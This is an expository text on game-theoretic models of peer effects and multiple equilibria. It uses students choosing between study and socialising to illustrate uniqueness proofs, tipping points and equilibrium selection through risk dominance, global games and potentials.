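When tastes vary more, fewer students are close to indifferent at any one turnout. A rise of ten percentage points in expected turnout raises the value of going out by 1. This can change the minds of up to 42 students in 100 if tastes have a standard deviation of 1, but at most 15 if it is 3. The slope of the group's response is the value of company multiplied by the density of students who are close to indifferent, so more varied tastes reduce the slope.

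Even 15 in 100 is more than the ten-point rise that caused it, so the response is still steep enough in places for several equilibria. There is only one because the preference for studying is too strong, as it was in the continuous game with b = 1.3. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 4.5, the slope is below 1 everywhere, and there is a single equilibrium however much or little studying is worth.

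As thresholds become more varied, the high equilibrium disappears first because most students in this game go out only if more than half of the others do. In Granovetter's crowd, where the average threshold was 25%, greater variety removed the low equilibrium instead, and the number of rioters jumped to nearly the whole crowd.

A circle of friends can have several equilibria even when the whole year group has only one. Students tend to choose friends who are like them, so tastes vary less within a circle than across the year. Suppose the standard deviation of tastes across the year is 3. If everybody mixes, the year group has one equilibrium. A circle with the same average tastes but a standard deviation of 2, whose members respond only to one another, has three.

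### Which friends count

So far, students have responded to an average. Boucher, Rendall and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects*, allow some friends to count for more than others. A student who chooses effort y, when the friends' norm is N, gets

αy + θ₁yN − y²/2 − (θ₂/2)(y − N)²

The private motive is α, θ₁ measures how much friends' effort adds to the value of one's own, and θ₂ is the penalty for standing out. The best response is

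y = (1 − λ₂)α + (λ₁ + λ₂)N

where λ₁ = θ₁/(1 + θ₂) and λ₂ = θ₂/(1 + θ₂).

The norm is the r-th root of the average of the friends' efforts, each raised to the power r. If three friends' efforts are 1, 2 and 6, the norm is 3 when r is 1, which is the ordinary average, 3.7 when r is 2, and 1.8 when r is −1. The norm approaches the highest of the friends' efforts as r grows and the lowest as r falls.

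Boucher and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium exists if λ₁ is positive and λ₁ + λ₂ is below 1. When r is 1 or more, the best response is a contraction and the earlier argument applies. When r is below 1, the best response need not be a contraction. Suppose r is −1, λ₁ + λ₂ is 0.8, and a student has two friends whose efforts are 0.1 and 1. If the first friend's effort rises by 0.1, the norm rises from 0.18 to 0.33 and the student's effort rises by 0.12, which is more than the friend's did even though total influence is below 1.

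For these cases the proof starts from the least and greatest equilibria, which exist because the game is supermodular. If they differ, the straight line from the greatest through the least can be extended until one student's effort reaches zero. When r is 1 or less, that student's best response is concave, meaning that it bends downwards along any straight line. It equals the student's effort at both equilibria, so it cannot exceed that effort on the extended part of the line, which ends where the effort is zero. But a student with a positive private motive always chooses some effort, whatever the others do, so the two equilibria must be the same.

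Whether there is only one equilibrium depends on what the model assumes about both the strength of peer influence and the private motive. The continuous game has the same payoff with α = −0.6, θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0, plus an upper limit on time. Reducing θ₁ to 0.8 would leave no-party as the only equilibrium. Raising α to 0.1 instead would leave only all-party, because students would go out even if nobody else did.

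Boucher and colleagues estimate the model on more than 70,000 students in 134 schools from the Add Health survey. They separate the value of company from conformity by comparing students who have friends with the 14 to 15% who named none. A characteristic such as age has its full effect on an isolated student, but conformity shrinks that effect for a student with friends. The table includes six of the ten activities they study.

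| Activity | Value of company (λ₁) | Conformity (λ₂) | Total | Power (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School grades | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 372 |
| Study effort | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Social clubs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| Smoking | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.7 |
| Drinking | −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| Trouble at school | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.30 | −386 |

Almost all of the peer influence on a student's grades comes from the friend with the best marks, and almost all of the influence on trouble at school comes from the best-behaved friend. Students also adjust their study effort towards their more studious friends and their drinking towards those who drink less. Boucher and colleagues advise against taking the exact figures literally, partly because the model treats friendships as given when students choose them.

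### Comparing equilibria by ratio

A yes-or-no decision needs a different proof. *When the Norm is Wrong* applies the same flexible norm to how likely people think their neighbours are to act. Each person's own probability of acting is an S-shaped function of the norm, as in Brock and Durlauf's model, so it is neither convex nor concave throughout, and it is not always a contraction.

The proof again uses the least and greatest equilibria, which Tarski's theorem provides, but compares them by ratio. It assumes that a person's probability of acting rises by a smaller percentage than the norm does. Suppose the two equilibria differ, and that the largest ratio between any one person's probabilities in them is 1.5. Nobody's norm can then be more than 1.5 times as high in the greatest equilibrium as in the least, because multiplying every probability by 1.5 multiplies the norm by 1.5. Everyone's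 probability of acting is therefore less than 1.5 times as high, which contradicts the supposition that the largest ratio is 1.5.

This assumption allows some responses that moderate influence rules out. For example, if the norm rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the response rises from 0.6 to 0.72, the slope is 1.2, which is too steep for moderate influence. The assumption allows this response because it rises by 20%, less than the norm's 25%.

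The assumption can hold without any limit on peer influence. With logistic tastes, it is enough that each person would act with a probability above about 12% when expecting no one else to. If every student were that likely to go out to an empty bar, a class could not have both a low and a high equilibrium, however much students valued company. Alternatively, if people respond to the plain average, the assumption holds if going from no neighbours acting to all of them acting adds less than 4 to the payoff difference. The logistic curve has a maximum slope of a quarter, so the slope of the response then stays below 1.

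*When the Norm is Wrong* tests the model on the take-up of microfinance in Indian villages and rejects the plain average in favour of a norm close to the neighbour most likely to join. Imposing the average makes the estimated value of company more than three times as large and the estimate for conformity about 25% smaller. These errors partly cancel out, so total peer influence is only about 9% too high for a household with an average number of connections.

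Some very well-connected households in these villages respond more than proportionally, so the theorem doesn't cover the full sample. But repeated best responses reach the same outcome whether they start from nobody joining or everybody joining, which confirms that the equilibrium is unique. For some groups of villages, divided by caste or wealth, uniqueness is not guaranteed.

### What a model with one equilibrium can miss

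Every total in the table of student activities is below 1, but this is weak evidence against all-party and no-party outcomes. In the model of Boucher and colleagues, the response to the norm has the same slope everywhere. In Brock and Durlauf's model with βJ = 1.5, the slope is 1.5 at the tipping point but only 0.39 at each stable equilibrium. Classes spend little time near a tipping point, so most data would come from classes near a stable equilibrium. A researcher who fitted a straight line to those classes would find moderate influence and conclude that there was only one equilibrium.

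Two other features of the estimates make a second equilibrium harder to find. First, Boucher and colleagues give each school its own baseline, which absorbs whatever all its students have in common. If one school were at a high-drinking equilibrium and another at a low one, the baselines would absorb most of the difference. Second, the theory assumes that everybody chooses a positive amount, but many students never smoke or drink, so the researchers add 1 to every recorded level before estimating the model. A school where nobody drinks would then look like one where everybody drinks the same small amount for private reasons.

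Data can be evidence for or against multiple equilibria only if the model being estimated allows for them. Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011) estimated such a model of teenage smoking in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria* and found that multiple equilibria were widespread.

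## Choosing study effort and social effort together

In *Party On* and in both numerical games, time with friends takes away from study. But friends also explain problem sets to one another, and a student who works hard gets more out of such friends. *Social Interactions and Spillovers* (Cabrales, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2010) models this case. Its example is parents who help their children with homework and pick up advice from other parents at school events, but the equations apply equally well to students. Each student chooses a study effort and a social effort, and each effort makes the other more worthwhile.

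### How social effort becomes links

If kᵢ is student i's study effort and sᵢ the student's social effort, the payoff is

bᵢkᵢ + a × (sum over classmates of gᵢⱼkᵢkⱼ) − ckᵢ²/2 − sᵢ²/2

The student's type, bᵢ, is the return to studying alone. The second term is the synergy between students who both work hard, which is proportional to the strength of their link, gᵢⱼ. The last two terms are the costs of effort. There is no time budget, so socialising does not directly reduce study.

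Students choose how much to socialise, but not with whom. The link between i and j is

gᵢⱼ = sᵢsⱼ / (sum of everyone's social effort)

*Party On* also multiplies the two students' social efforts, but without the division. Cabrales and colleagues justify the division by imagining evenings at which guests talk in random pairs. A student who attends ten evenings has ten conversations, mostly with the classmates who go out most. In a large class, a student's links therefore add up to the student's own social effort and don't increase with class size. Without the division, the benefits of socialising would grow without limit as the class grew.

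### Two equations for a large class

Let K be the average study effort of the people a student meets. The student's best choices satisfy

sᵢ = aKkᵢ and ckᵢ = bᵢ + aKsᵢ

Both efforts are then proportional to the student's type, so we can write them as bᵢk and bᵢs, with the same k and s for everyone. Substituting these into the two conditions gives

s = Ak² and k(c − As) = 1

where A is a times the sum of all the squared types, divided by the sum of the types.

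The quantity A combines the strength of synergy with the mix of students. If a is 2 and everyone's type is 0.1, A is 0.2. If half the class has type 0.05 and half has type 0.15, the average type is still 0.1, but A rises to 0.25. The 0.15 students socialise three times as much as the others, so they account for three quarters of everyone's conversations. As a result, the average person a student meets is harder-working than the average student.

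Cabrales and colleagues solve the equations for a = 2, c = 1 and a common type of 0.1. The two solutions are k = 1.05 with s = 0.22, and k = 4.39 with s = 3.86. Multiplying k and s by 0.1 gives the actual efforts. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody socialises.

| Equilibrium | Study effort | Social effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No socialising | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Low | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.0052 |
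| High | 0.439 | 0.386 | 0.0220 |

Everyone prefers the high equilibrium, where students both study and socialise far more. In the low equilibrium, students' effort and payoffs are only about 5% higher than those of a student working alone.

### An equilibrium that is strict but unstable

A student who socialises when nobody else does spends effort and meets nobody. Any student who deviates alone is therefore strictly worse off, so the equilibrium without socialising is strict. Strict equilibria usually survive small disturbances, because a small change in what others do changes payoffs only slightly.

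That is not true here. Suppose everyone else in a very large class starts to go out a little. A student who goes out will then always find a partner, so the value of the first unit of social effort jumps from 0 to 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. The student's best response rises from 0 to about 0.021, almost the level in the low equilibrium, and the class never returns to zero.

The jump comes from the rule for forming links, which lets a student have plenty of company even when the class hardly ever goes out. Under the rule in *Party On*, a student gains little from going out when classmates barely socialise, so a small disturbance can die away. Whether a class can get stuck at no-party therefore depends partly on whether a few keen students can provide enough company for anyone who goes out.

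Canen, Jackson and Trebbi (2016), in *Social Interactions and Legislative Activity*, extend the model to members of the US Congress and estimate large complementarities between their efforts. They note in their *Online Appendix* (2023) that when legislators respond to one another's previous choices, they never start socialising if nobody socialises at first, but keep socialising indefinitely from any other starting point.

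### The high equilibrium as a tipping point

Cabrales and colleagues state that both the low and the high equilibrium are stable. In their proof, students gradually adjust each type of effort in whichever direction raises their payoff. A single classmate has almost no effect on a student in a large class, so they set all such effects to zero. But the combined effect of all classmates does not vanish as the class grows, just as it did not in the continuous game.

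The proof therefore establishes only that one student who strays from the equilibrium will return to it. The whole class may behave differently. If everybody else's study effort is k times their type, a student's best response is 1/(c − A²k²) times their own type, or 1/(1 − 0.04k²) with these numbers. The slope of this multiple with respect to k is 0.09 at the low equilibrium and 6.8 at the high one. If the class starts at k = 4.3, just below the high equilibrium, k falls to 3.84, 2.44, 1.31 and 1.07, and settles at the low equilibrium. If the class starts at 4.5, k rises to 5.26, after which students want to increase their efforts without limit. Under the gradual adjustment used in the proof, the class also moves away from the high equilibrium when everyone moves together.

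Cabrales and colleagues suggest that multiple equilibria could explain why similar children do very differently at school in different places. As the model stands, only one of its equilibria could last, which weakens this explanation.

### Why better returns lower effort

Another surprising result concerns a rise in A, which could come from stronger synergy or from a greater mix of types. With c = 1, the solutions are:

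| A | Low k | Low s | High k | High s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 9.46 | 8.94 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.22 | 4.39 | 3.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 2.62 | 2.06 |
| 0.385 | 1.50 | 0.87 | 1.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | none | none | none | none |

As synergy becomes more valuable, both efforts rise at the low equilibrium but fall at the high one. Social effort changes by a larger percentage than study effort at both equilibria, because s depends on the square of k. For example, when A rises from 0.2 to 0.3, study effort at the low equilibrium rises by 8% and social effort by 75%.

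Cabrales and colleagues explain the fall in effort at the high equilibrium as students substituting better returns for social effort. A simpler explanation is that the high equilibrium is a tipping point, and tipping points fall when the action becomes more attractive. In the two-action game, if going out becomes more attractive, a smaller crowd is enough to draw people out. Similarly, when synergy is stronger, students need less effort from their classmates to justify a high effort of their own.

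Students at the high equilibrium can respond to a rise in A by working more, even though the rise lowers that equilibrium. Suppose A rises from 0.2 to 0.21 while the class is at k = 4.39. The high equilibrium falls to 4.15, but each student's best response is now about 6.7, so effort goes up.

At the low equilibrium, raising the weaker students' type can also make the stronger students worse off. Suppose half the class has type 0.15 and the other half improves from 0.02 to 0.05. A falls from 0.27 to 0.25, because the weaker students now go out more and take up a larger share of everyone's conversations. The stronger students' payoffs fall by about 1.5%.

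### Why the interior equilibria disappear

Putting s = Ak² into the other equation gives

ck − A²k³ = 1

As k increases, the left side rises and then falls. It peaks at 2(c/3)^1.5/A, when k = √(c/3)/A. If A is greater than 2(c/3)^1.5, the left side never reaches 1, so there is no interior equilibrium. The low and high equilibria meet when A equals this limit, which is about 0.385 for c = 1.

Above this limit, students keep raising their effort in response to one another. With A = 0.4, a class that starts near k = 1 reaches 1.5 after about five rounds and 2.3 after ten. The next response is 7.1, and after that no finite effort is best.

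### Is there such a thing as too much effort?

Cabrales and colleagues conclude that the efficient outcome, which maximises the total payoff, lies between the low and high equilibria. Effort would then be too low in the low equilibrium and too high in the high one, where keen people meet and drive each other on. The excess is surprising because students ignore the benefit that their study brings to the people they meet, so we would expect them to study too little in any interior equilibrium.

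They argue that a planner who accounted for these benefits would face the same two equations with 2A in place of A. Raising A brings the two equilibria closer together, so the planner's solutions would lie between them.

The argument fails for the paper's own example, because doubling A gives 0.4, above the limit, and the planner's equations then have no solution. The doubling is also correct only for study. When one student goes out more, others spend more time with that student and less with everyone else. If all students study equally hard, nobody gains or loses from this change, and a formula elsewhere in the paper also implies this.

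No outcome is efficient if effort is unlimited. If everyone in the example chose a study effort of 1 and a social effort of 2, each would get 1.6, compared with 0.022 at the high equilibrium. With efforts of 2 and 8, each would get 30.2. Even at the high equilibrium, everyone would gain if all studied a little more.

### Adding a limit on time

Cabrales and colleagues call unlimited effort "slightly artificial" and suggest limiting kᵢ + sᵢ to some total T. They note that the high equilibrium disappears if the limit is tight enough, and that new equilibria can appear at the limit.

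Suppose T is 1 in the example. The low and high equilibria are unchanged, but there is now another in which students use all their time, spending 0.52 on study and 0.48 on socialising. Each student's payoff is 0.063, almost three times that at the high equilibrium. The new equilibrium is stable, so the game has the same pattern as the continuous game, with a stable equilibrium on either side of a tipping point. But the sociable class now studies five times as much as the quiet one, whereas all-party in the continuous game left no time for study.

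With the limit in place, the efficient outcome would have everyone spend 0.63 on study and 0.37 on socialising, for a payoff of 0.090. Students would study more and socialise less than in the equilibrium at the limit, because their study benefits others.

If T is 0.8, the high equilibrium is no longer possible, since it needs 0.825. The equilibrium at the limit also disappears, because students whose classmates spend all their time on the two activities would rather do a little less. The low equilibrium is then the only one with any socialising. But if A is above 0.385, a limit restores an equilibrium with socialising because it stops the escalation.

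### Synergies that grow no faster than costs

The high equilibrium also depends on how quickly synergies grow. If everyone doubles both efforts, the synergy term becomes eight times as large but the costs become only four times as large, so the synergy term always exceeds the costs at high enough effort.

Albornoz, Cabrales and Hauk (2018), in *Occupational choice with endogenous spillovers*, instead use the square roots of both students' efforts in the synergy term. Doubling all efforts then quadruples both synergy and costs. If synergies are not too strong, there is exactly one interior equilibrium, and both efforts are below their efficient levels. With a synergy strength of 0.5 and the productivity terms set to 1, study effort is 1.07 and social effort 0.27, compared with efficient levels of 1.33 and 0.67. An equilibrium without socialising still exists, but it is unstable.

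In both models, students help each other and choose how much effort to put into studying and socialising. Whether they can end up in different equilibria depends on how synergy changes at high levels of effort, which researchers may rarely observe.

### When study and socialising get in each other's way

A late night can make the next day's reading harder even for a student with time to spare. Chen, Zenou and Zhou (2017), in *Multiple Activities in Networks*, allow two activities either to interfere with each other or to help each other. Their examples are crime with education and crime with drug use, but the activities could equally be socialising, x, and study, y. A student on a fixed network of friends gets

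px − x²/2 + qy − y²/2 − βxy + δ × (sum over friends of xxⱼ + yyⱼ)

where p and q are the private returns to the two activities and δ is the strength of peer influence. The activities are substitutes if β is positive and complements if it is negative. Friends' socialising encourages socialising, and their study encourages study.

Chen, Zenou and Zhou prove that there is a unique equilibrium if

δλ < 1 − |β|

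where λ is the spectral radius of the friendship network. If everyone has the same number of friends, λ is that number. When the activities are independent, β is 0 and total peer influence must be below 1, as before. Any interaction between the activities, in either direction, makes the condition stricter.

The reason comes from the sum and difference of a student's two first-order conditions. The sum determines the student's average effort, with an own effect of 1 + β, and the difference determines the balance between socialising and study, with an own effect of 1 − β. Peer influence has to be weaker than both own effects.

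Suppose that p and q are 1, β is 0.8 and each student's total peer influence, δλ, is 0.5. With independent activities, this would leave only one equilibrium. But if efforts cannot be negative, there are now three in which all students do the same:

| Equilibrium | Socialising | Study | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| All social | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All study | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the all-social equilibrium, the first unit of study would add 1 directly but reduce the value of socialising by 1.6. The mixed equilibrium is unstable because if the class shifts slightly towards one activity, each student wants to shift two and a half times as far. If β were −0.8 instead, each effort would raise the return to the other, and both would grow without limit.

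Chen, Zenou and Zhou cite a 2014 model by Belhaj and Deroïan in which each person divides a fixed total effort between two activities. Doing more of one therefore means doing less of the other, and the model can have several equilibria in which people specialise.

Even with a unique equilibrium, friends can raise one of a student's efforts and lower the other. Chen, Zenou and Zhou give an example with three people, one of whom is friends with both others. All three have a private return of 4 from one activity, which could be socialising, and 2 from the other, which could be study, and δ is 0.1. When β is 0.4, the central student socialises more than the others (4.8 compared with 4.4) but studies less (0.12 compared with 0.26). When β is 0.2, the central student does more of both.

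## Predicting which equilibrium will be played

The theory of supermodular games shows that rational players choose actions between those of the least and greatest equilibria. In the two-action game these are no-party and all-party, so the theory rules out neither. If students start from a known turnout and respond to it week by week, the 60% tipping point predicts the outcome: all-party if turnout starts above it and no-party if it starts below. This method can't be used for a new class, which has no earlier turnout to respond to.

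Economists have therefore proposed extra criteria for choosing between equilibria. In the two-action game, studying is worth 6 and going out is worth 10 times the share of others who go out. Most criteria favour studying, even though every student would get 10 if they all went out.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Here all-party is payoff-dominant, because it gives each student 10 instead of 6. The argument for predicting all-party is that students who know the payoffs can see it is best for everyone, so each can expect the others to aim for it.

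But a student who goes out may find the bar empty, while studying yields 6 for certain. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks each opponent is equally likely to take either action. A student who believes this expects about half the class to turn up, which makes going out worth 5, so everyone studying is the risk-dominant equilibrium. With only two students, comparing the losses from a wrong guess gives the same answer. A student who goes out alone gets 6 less than by studying, whereas one who studies when the other goes out gets 4 less than by going out.

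Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the criteria selected different equilibria. Harsanyi later changed his mind and published a theory in 1995 that did not use payoff dominance.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance depend on different parts of the payoffs. In the noisy version of the game, no-party becomes payoff-dominant, but risk dominance does not change because best responses stay the same. If studying were worth 4 instead of 6, all-party would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

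Payoff dominance is more convincing if students can talk first, provided they have reason to believe each other. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) discusses two players who can talk before choosing between a safe and a risky action. If each gains whenever the other takes the risk, each has a reason to encourage the other even while planning to play safe, so honest talk cannot always bring about the better outcome. For example, if the bar's profits paid for new library chairs, a student who planned to study would still tell everyone else to go out. Noise from the party makes such encouragement more credible, because a student who plans to study wants a quiet evening and has no reason to tell others to go out.

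### Small errors about the payoffs

Both criteria assume what students believe about each other. A global game is an attempt to derive those beliefs from a version of the game in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions, only the risk-dominant equilibrium remains as these errors become very small. Morris and Shin extended the argument to large groups.

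Suppose that studying is worth the same amount t to everyone, but nobody knows t exactly. Each student initially regards all values of t over a wide range as equally likely, then sees an estimate equal to t plus an individual error. If everyone knew t, students would go out even to an empty bar when t was below 0, and would study even if everyone else went out when t was above 10. If t was between 0 and 10, no-party and all-party would both be equilibria.

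With the errors there is only one equilibrium, in which students go out if their estimate is below 5 and study if it is above. To see why, suppose that students go out when their estimate is below some cutoff. A student whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff knows that the others' estimates are close by, but not how many of them are lower. The student's estimate is equally likely to have any rank in the class, so every turnout from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The average turnout is 50%, which makes going out worth 5. A student at the cutoff must be indifferent between going out and studying, so studying must also be worth 5, and the cutoff is therefore 5.

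This holds whatever the size of the errors or the shape of their distribution. Let k be the cutoff and F(e) the probability that an error is below e. The student at the cutoff has an error of k − t, and classmates go out if their errors are below that. In a large class, turnout is therefore F(k − t), the share of errors below this student's own. As far as the student knows, that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

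Repeated elimination rules out the other equilibria. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Students whose estimates are above 10 study. A student with an estimate of 9 then reasons that about 24% of classmates have estimates above 10. Even if all the others go out, going out is worth only 7.6, so this student studies too. The same reasoning, starting from the lowest estimates, shows that students with low estimates go out. The table gives the range of estimates for which each round determines students' choices.

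| Round | Students study if their estimate is above | Students go out if their estimate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 5.7 | 4.3 |

Both limits continue towards 5. By the seventh round, studying is the only reasonable choice for a student who thinks it is worth 6. So when t is between 5 and 10 and the errors are small, nearly everyone studies, although they would all be better off at the party.

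With smaller errors, each round of reasoning settles the choice for a narrower range of estimates. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it takes about 40 rounds to reach an estimate of 6, and no student reasons through that many. Morris and Shin reply that students can reach the same decision more simply, by estimating t, treating every turnout as equally likely, and choosing the better action.

The elimination can start only if students think one action might be best whatever the others do. If everyone knew that t lay between 1 and 9, no action could be eliminated in the first round, and "always study" and "always go out" would both remain equilibria. Values of t above 10 determine what students do at 6, even if those values are very unlikely. Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, show that a different argument works without this assumption. Their two-player example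 has three equilibria, and no payoff makes either action best regardless of what the other player does. Only the equilibrium in which both players always choose the risk-dominant action survives every small change in what they know.

Tiny errors in students' estimates are enough to leave one equilibrium, whereas differences in taste had to reach a standard deviation of about 2.6 to do so in this game. Each student's taste was independent of the others', so students could predict turnout accurately. In the global game, students' estimates are correlated. Students know roughly what everyone else has seen, but those near the cutoff cannot tell which side of it their classmates are on.

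### When half the class is not the same as any turnout

In the two-action game, a student makes the same choice whether they believe that each classmate decides by tossing a coin or that every turnout is equally likely. Both beliefs give an average turnout of 50%, and only the average matters because the value of going out rises linearly with turnout. When payoffs are not linear, the two beliefs can lead to different choices.

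Suppose that studying is worth 6, and that going out is worth 10 if a band plays and 0 if it does not. The band plays only if more than 45% of the other students come. If each of 100 classmates tosses a coin to decide whether to go, the band plays with a probability of about 82%. Going out is then worth 8.2 on average, which is better than studying. If every turnout is equally likely, the probability is about 55% and going out is worth only 5.5, so studying is better. Global games use this second belief. Oyama (2023), in *Global Games I*, calls the best action under it the Laplacian action and treats it as a generalisation of risk dominance.

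Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the theory to games with complementarity and any number of players and actions. They proved that one outcome survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on how the errors are distributed. Morris and Shin mention an example with two players and four actions, and another with one large currency trader and many small ones, where the outcome depends on whether the large trader or the small ones have better information. A class with one very popular student could be similar.

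When all students have the same payoffs and only two actions, the distribution does not affect the cutoff. Morris and Shin check this with three players, two of whom have far more accurate estimates than the third. At the cutoff, none of them considers every turnout equally likely, but their different beliefs balance out and the cutoff stays the same.

### Public information

Students may also share a public estimate of t, for example when a lecturer tells the whole class how useful this week's reading will be for the exam. Morris and Shin show that the equilibrium is then unique only if private estimates are accurate enough compared with the public one. In the two-action game, if the public estimate has a standard error of 1, the private errors must have a standard deviation below about 0.34. If the public standard error is 0.5, this limit falls to about 0.09. Above the limit, there are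 again several equilibria for some public estimates.

Even with one equilibrium, the announcement can have a very large effect. Suppose private errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the public estimate has a standard error of 1. A student who combines the two estimates sensibly gives the public one a weight of only 8%. But if the lecturer says 6, students go out only if their combined estimate is below 1.8, and if the lecturer says 4, they go out if it is below 8.2. So when studying is worth 6 but the lecturer says 4, almost the whole class goes out, although their own information indicates that 4 is too low. They follow the announcement because it helps them predict each other.

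Morris and Shin cite indirect evidence from television advertising. In 1998 the economist Michael Chwe studied advertisements during the Super Bowl, the American football final, where advertising cost more per viewer than in smaller broadcasts. He found that the advertisers who pay extra for large audiences sell goods that people prefer to buy when others do. Such goods plausibly included beer and Macintosh computers, but not batteries.

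*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* describes a related objection from several other papers. Where coordination matters, people's behaviour usually produces public information, such as market prices, that they can use to coordinate. Students can see how full the bar was last week and who has replied to an invitation. The assumption that private information dominates is therefore least plausible for a class that has been together for a while.

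### Beliefs that can select either equilibrium

Weinstein and Yildiz raise a more basic objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, where they show that the selected outcome depends on the kind of uncertainty a theorist adds. One of their examples, based on Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 "email game", has the same payoffs, apart from scale, as the two-action game with two students.

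Studying is worth the same amount to both students, Maya and Tom. That amount is equally likely to be 6 or 14, and only Maya learns which. If it is 6, Maya's phone automatically sends a message to Tom's. Tom's phone sends a confirmation, Maya's phone confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost.

1. If Maya knows that studying is worth 14, Maya studies.
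2. If Tom's phone receives nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that studying is worth 14, so Tom studies.
3. If Maya's phone has sent one message and had no reply, there is a two-thirds chance that the message never arrived and that Tom is studying. Going out is worth at most a third of 10, so Maya studies even though studying is worth only 6.
4. If Tom's phone has received one message and no more, there is a two-thirds chance that its confirmation got lost. In that case Maya is studying, so Tom studies too.

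The argument holds for any number of messages. After a long exchange, both students know that studying is worth 6, know that the other knows it, and so on through many levels, yet both study.

If −2 replaces 14, studying may be worse than doing nothing. At each step, a student is at least two-thirds sure that the other will go out, which makes going out worth at least 6.7. Both therefore go out, again after any number of messages. In both versions the students end up almost certain of the same payoffs, but they make opposite choices.

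Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds generally. If repeated elimination leaves a player with several reasonable actions, a very small change in the player's beliefs can make any one of them the only one left. The theorem assumes that, for each action, some possible payoffs would make it the best choice whatever the other players do. On this view, a modeller who uses a global game chooses between theories of what students think about each other instead of choosing between equilibria.

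One reply is that the email game is a large change when viewed from the start, because the other value of studying then has a probability of one half. In 1997 Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris asked what happens if the intended payoffs are almost certain from the start. Some games of that kind still force both students to study, but none forces them to go out. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this, but argue that many real situations have no starting point at which everyone agreed on the probabilities.

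Penta (2013) replies that relaxing every assumption about payoffs at once is often too demanding. For example, if everyone knows that studying is never worth less than 0, and knows that everyone else knows it, the version with −2 cannot arise. No-party is then always an equilibrium, so no beliefs can make going out the only reasonable choice.

*Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* describes another source of uniform beliefs besides private errors. Players decide how much to learn about the payoffs, but can never perfectly distinguish two extremely close values. As information becomes easier to get, one equilibrium remains, and players again act as if every turnout were equally likely.

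### The potential

Kajii and Morris call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost certainly the intended ones has an equilibrium close to it. Often the easiest way to find a robust equilibrium is to use a potential, a function that changes by exactly what a player gains whenever that player alone changes action. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the idea in 1996. Takashi Ui later proved that if only one outcome maximises the potential, that outcome is robust.

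In the two-action game, the potential is the running total of students' gains as they go out one at a time. The first student goes to an empty bar and gains −6, the second has one companion and gains −5.9, and so on up to the last, who gains 4. The total starts at 0 when nobody is out, falls to −183 around the tipping point, and rises to −101 when everyone is out. A student who switches to a better action always raises the potential, so the class moves to no-party or all-party and stays there. No-party has the higher potential, which makes it the robust equilibrium. If studying were worth less than 5, all-party would have the higher potential.

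The continuous game also has a potential. With t in place of 0.6 for the private advantage of study, the payoff is −tS − S²/2 + 2SM. If everyone socialises for a share S of the time, the potential per student is

S²/2 − tS

The complementarity term 2SM contributes S² here instead of 2S², because each pair of students shares one term in the potential but benefits twice in the payoffs. No-party gives a potential of 0 and all-party gives 0.5 − t. Both are equilibria whenever t is between 0 and 1, but the potential favours all-party only if t is below 0.5. With the original value of 0.6, the results are:

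| Share of time everyone spends socialising | Payoff per student | Potential per student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no-party) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 (tipping point) | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| 1 (all-party) | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The potential isn't any student's payoff, and students don't try to maximise it. It leaves out the benefit that one student's socialising brings to others, so it can rank the equilibria differently from how students would. Like risk dominance, it also doesn't account for noise or other nuisance factors.

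### Robustness when students differ

In *Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (2020), Daisuke Oyama and Satoru Takahashi study games with complementarity and two actions, including those that have no exact potential. They prove that, except in borderline cases, an outcome is robust if and only if it maximises a monotone potential, a looser kind of potential that tracks players' gains through inequalities. For no-party, the function must be highest when nobody goes out, and each student's gain from going out, multiplied by a positive weight for that student, must be no larger than the resulting change in the function.

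*Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Oyama, 2023) gives an equivalent test that is easier to picture. Some or all of the students line up in a random order, and each student in the line goes out with only those further ahead. Apart from borderline cases, no-party is robust if no way of randomly choosing the line makes going out worthwhile on average for every student who might be in it. In the class of 101, students in a full line have half the others ahead of them on average, so going out is worth 5, less than studying. Shorter lines provide even less company, so no-party passes the test.

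The same methods apply when students value studying differently. Suppose that studying is worth 2 to 50 of the students and 9 to the other 51. No-party and all-party are equilibria. So is a split in which only the first 50 go out, since each gets 4.9 from going out, which is more than 2, while each of the others would get 5 by joining them, which is less than 9. The potential is 0 at no-party, −54 at all-party and 22.5 at the split, so the split is the robust outcome. Criteria of this kind therefore don't always select the least or the greatest equilibrium.

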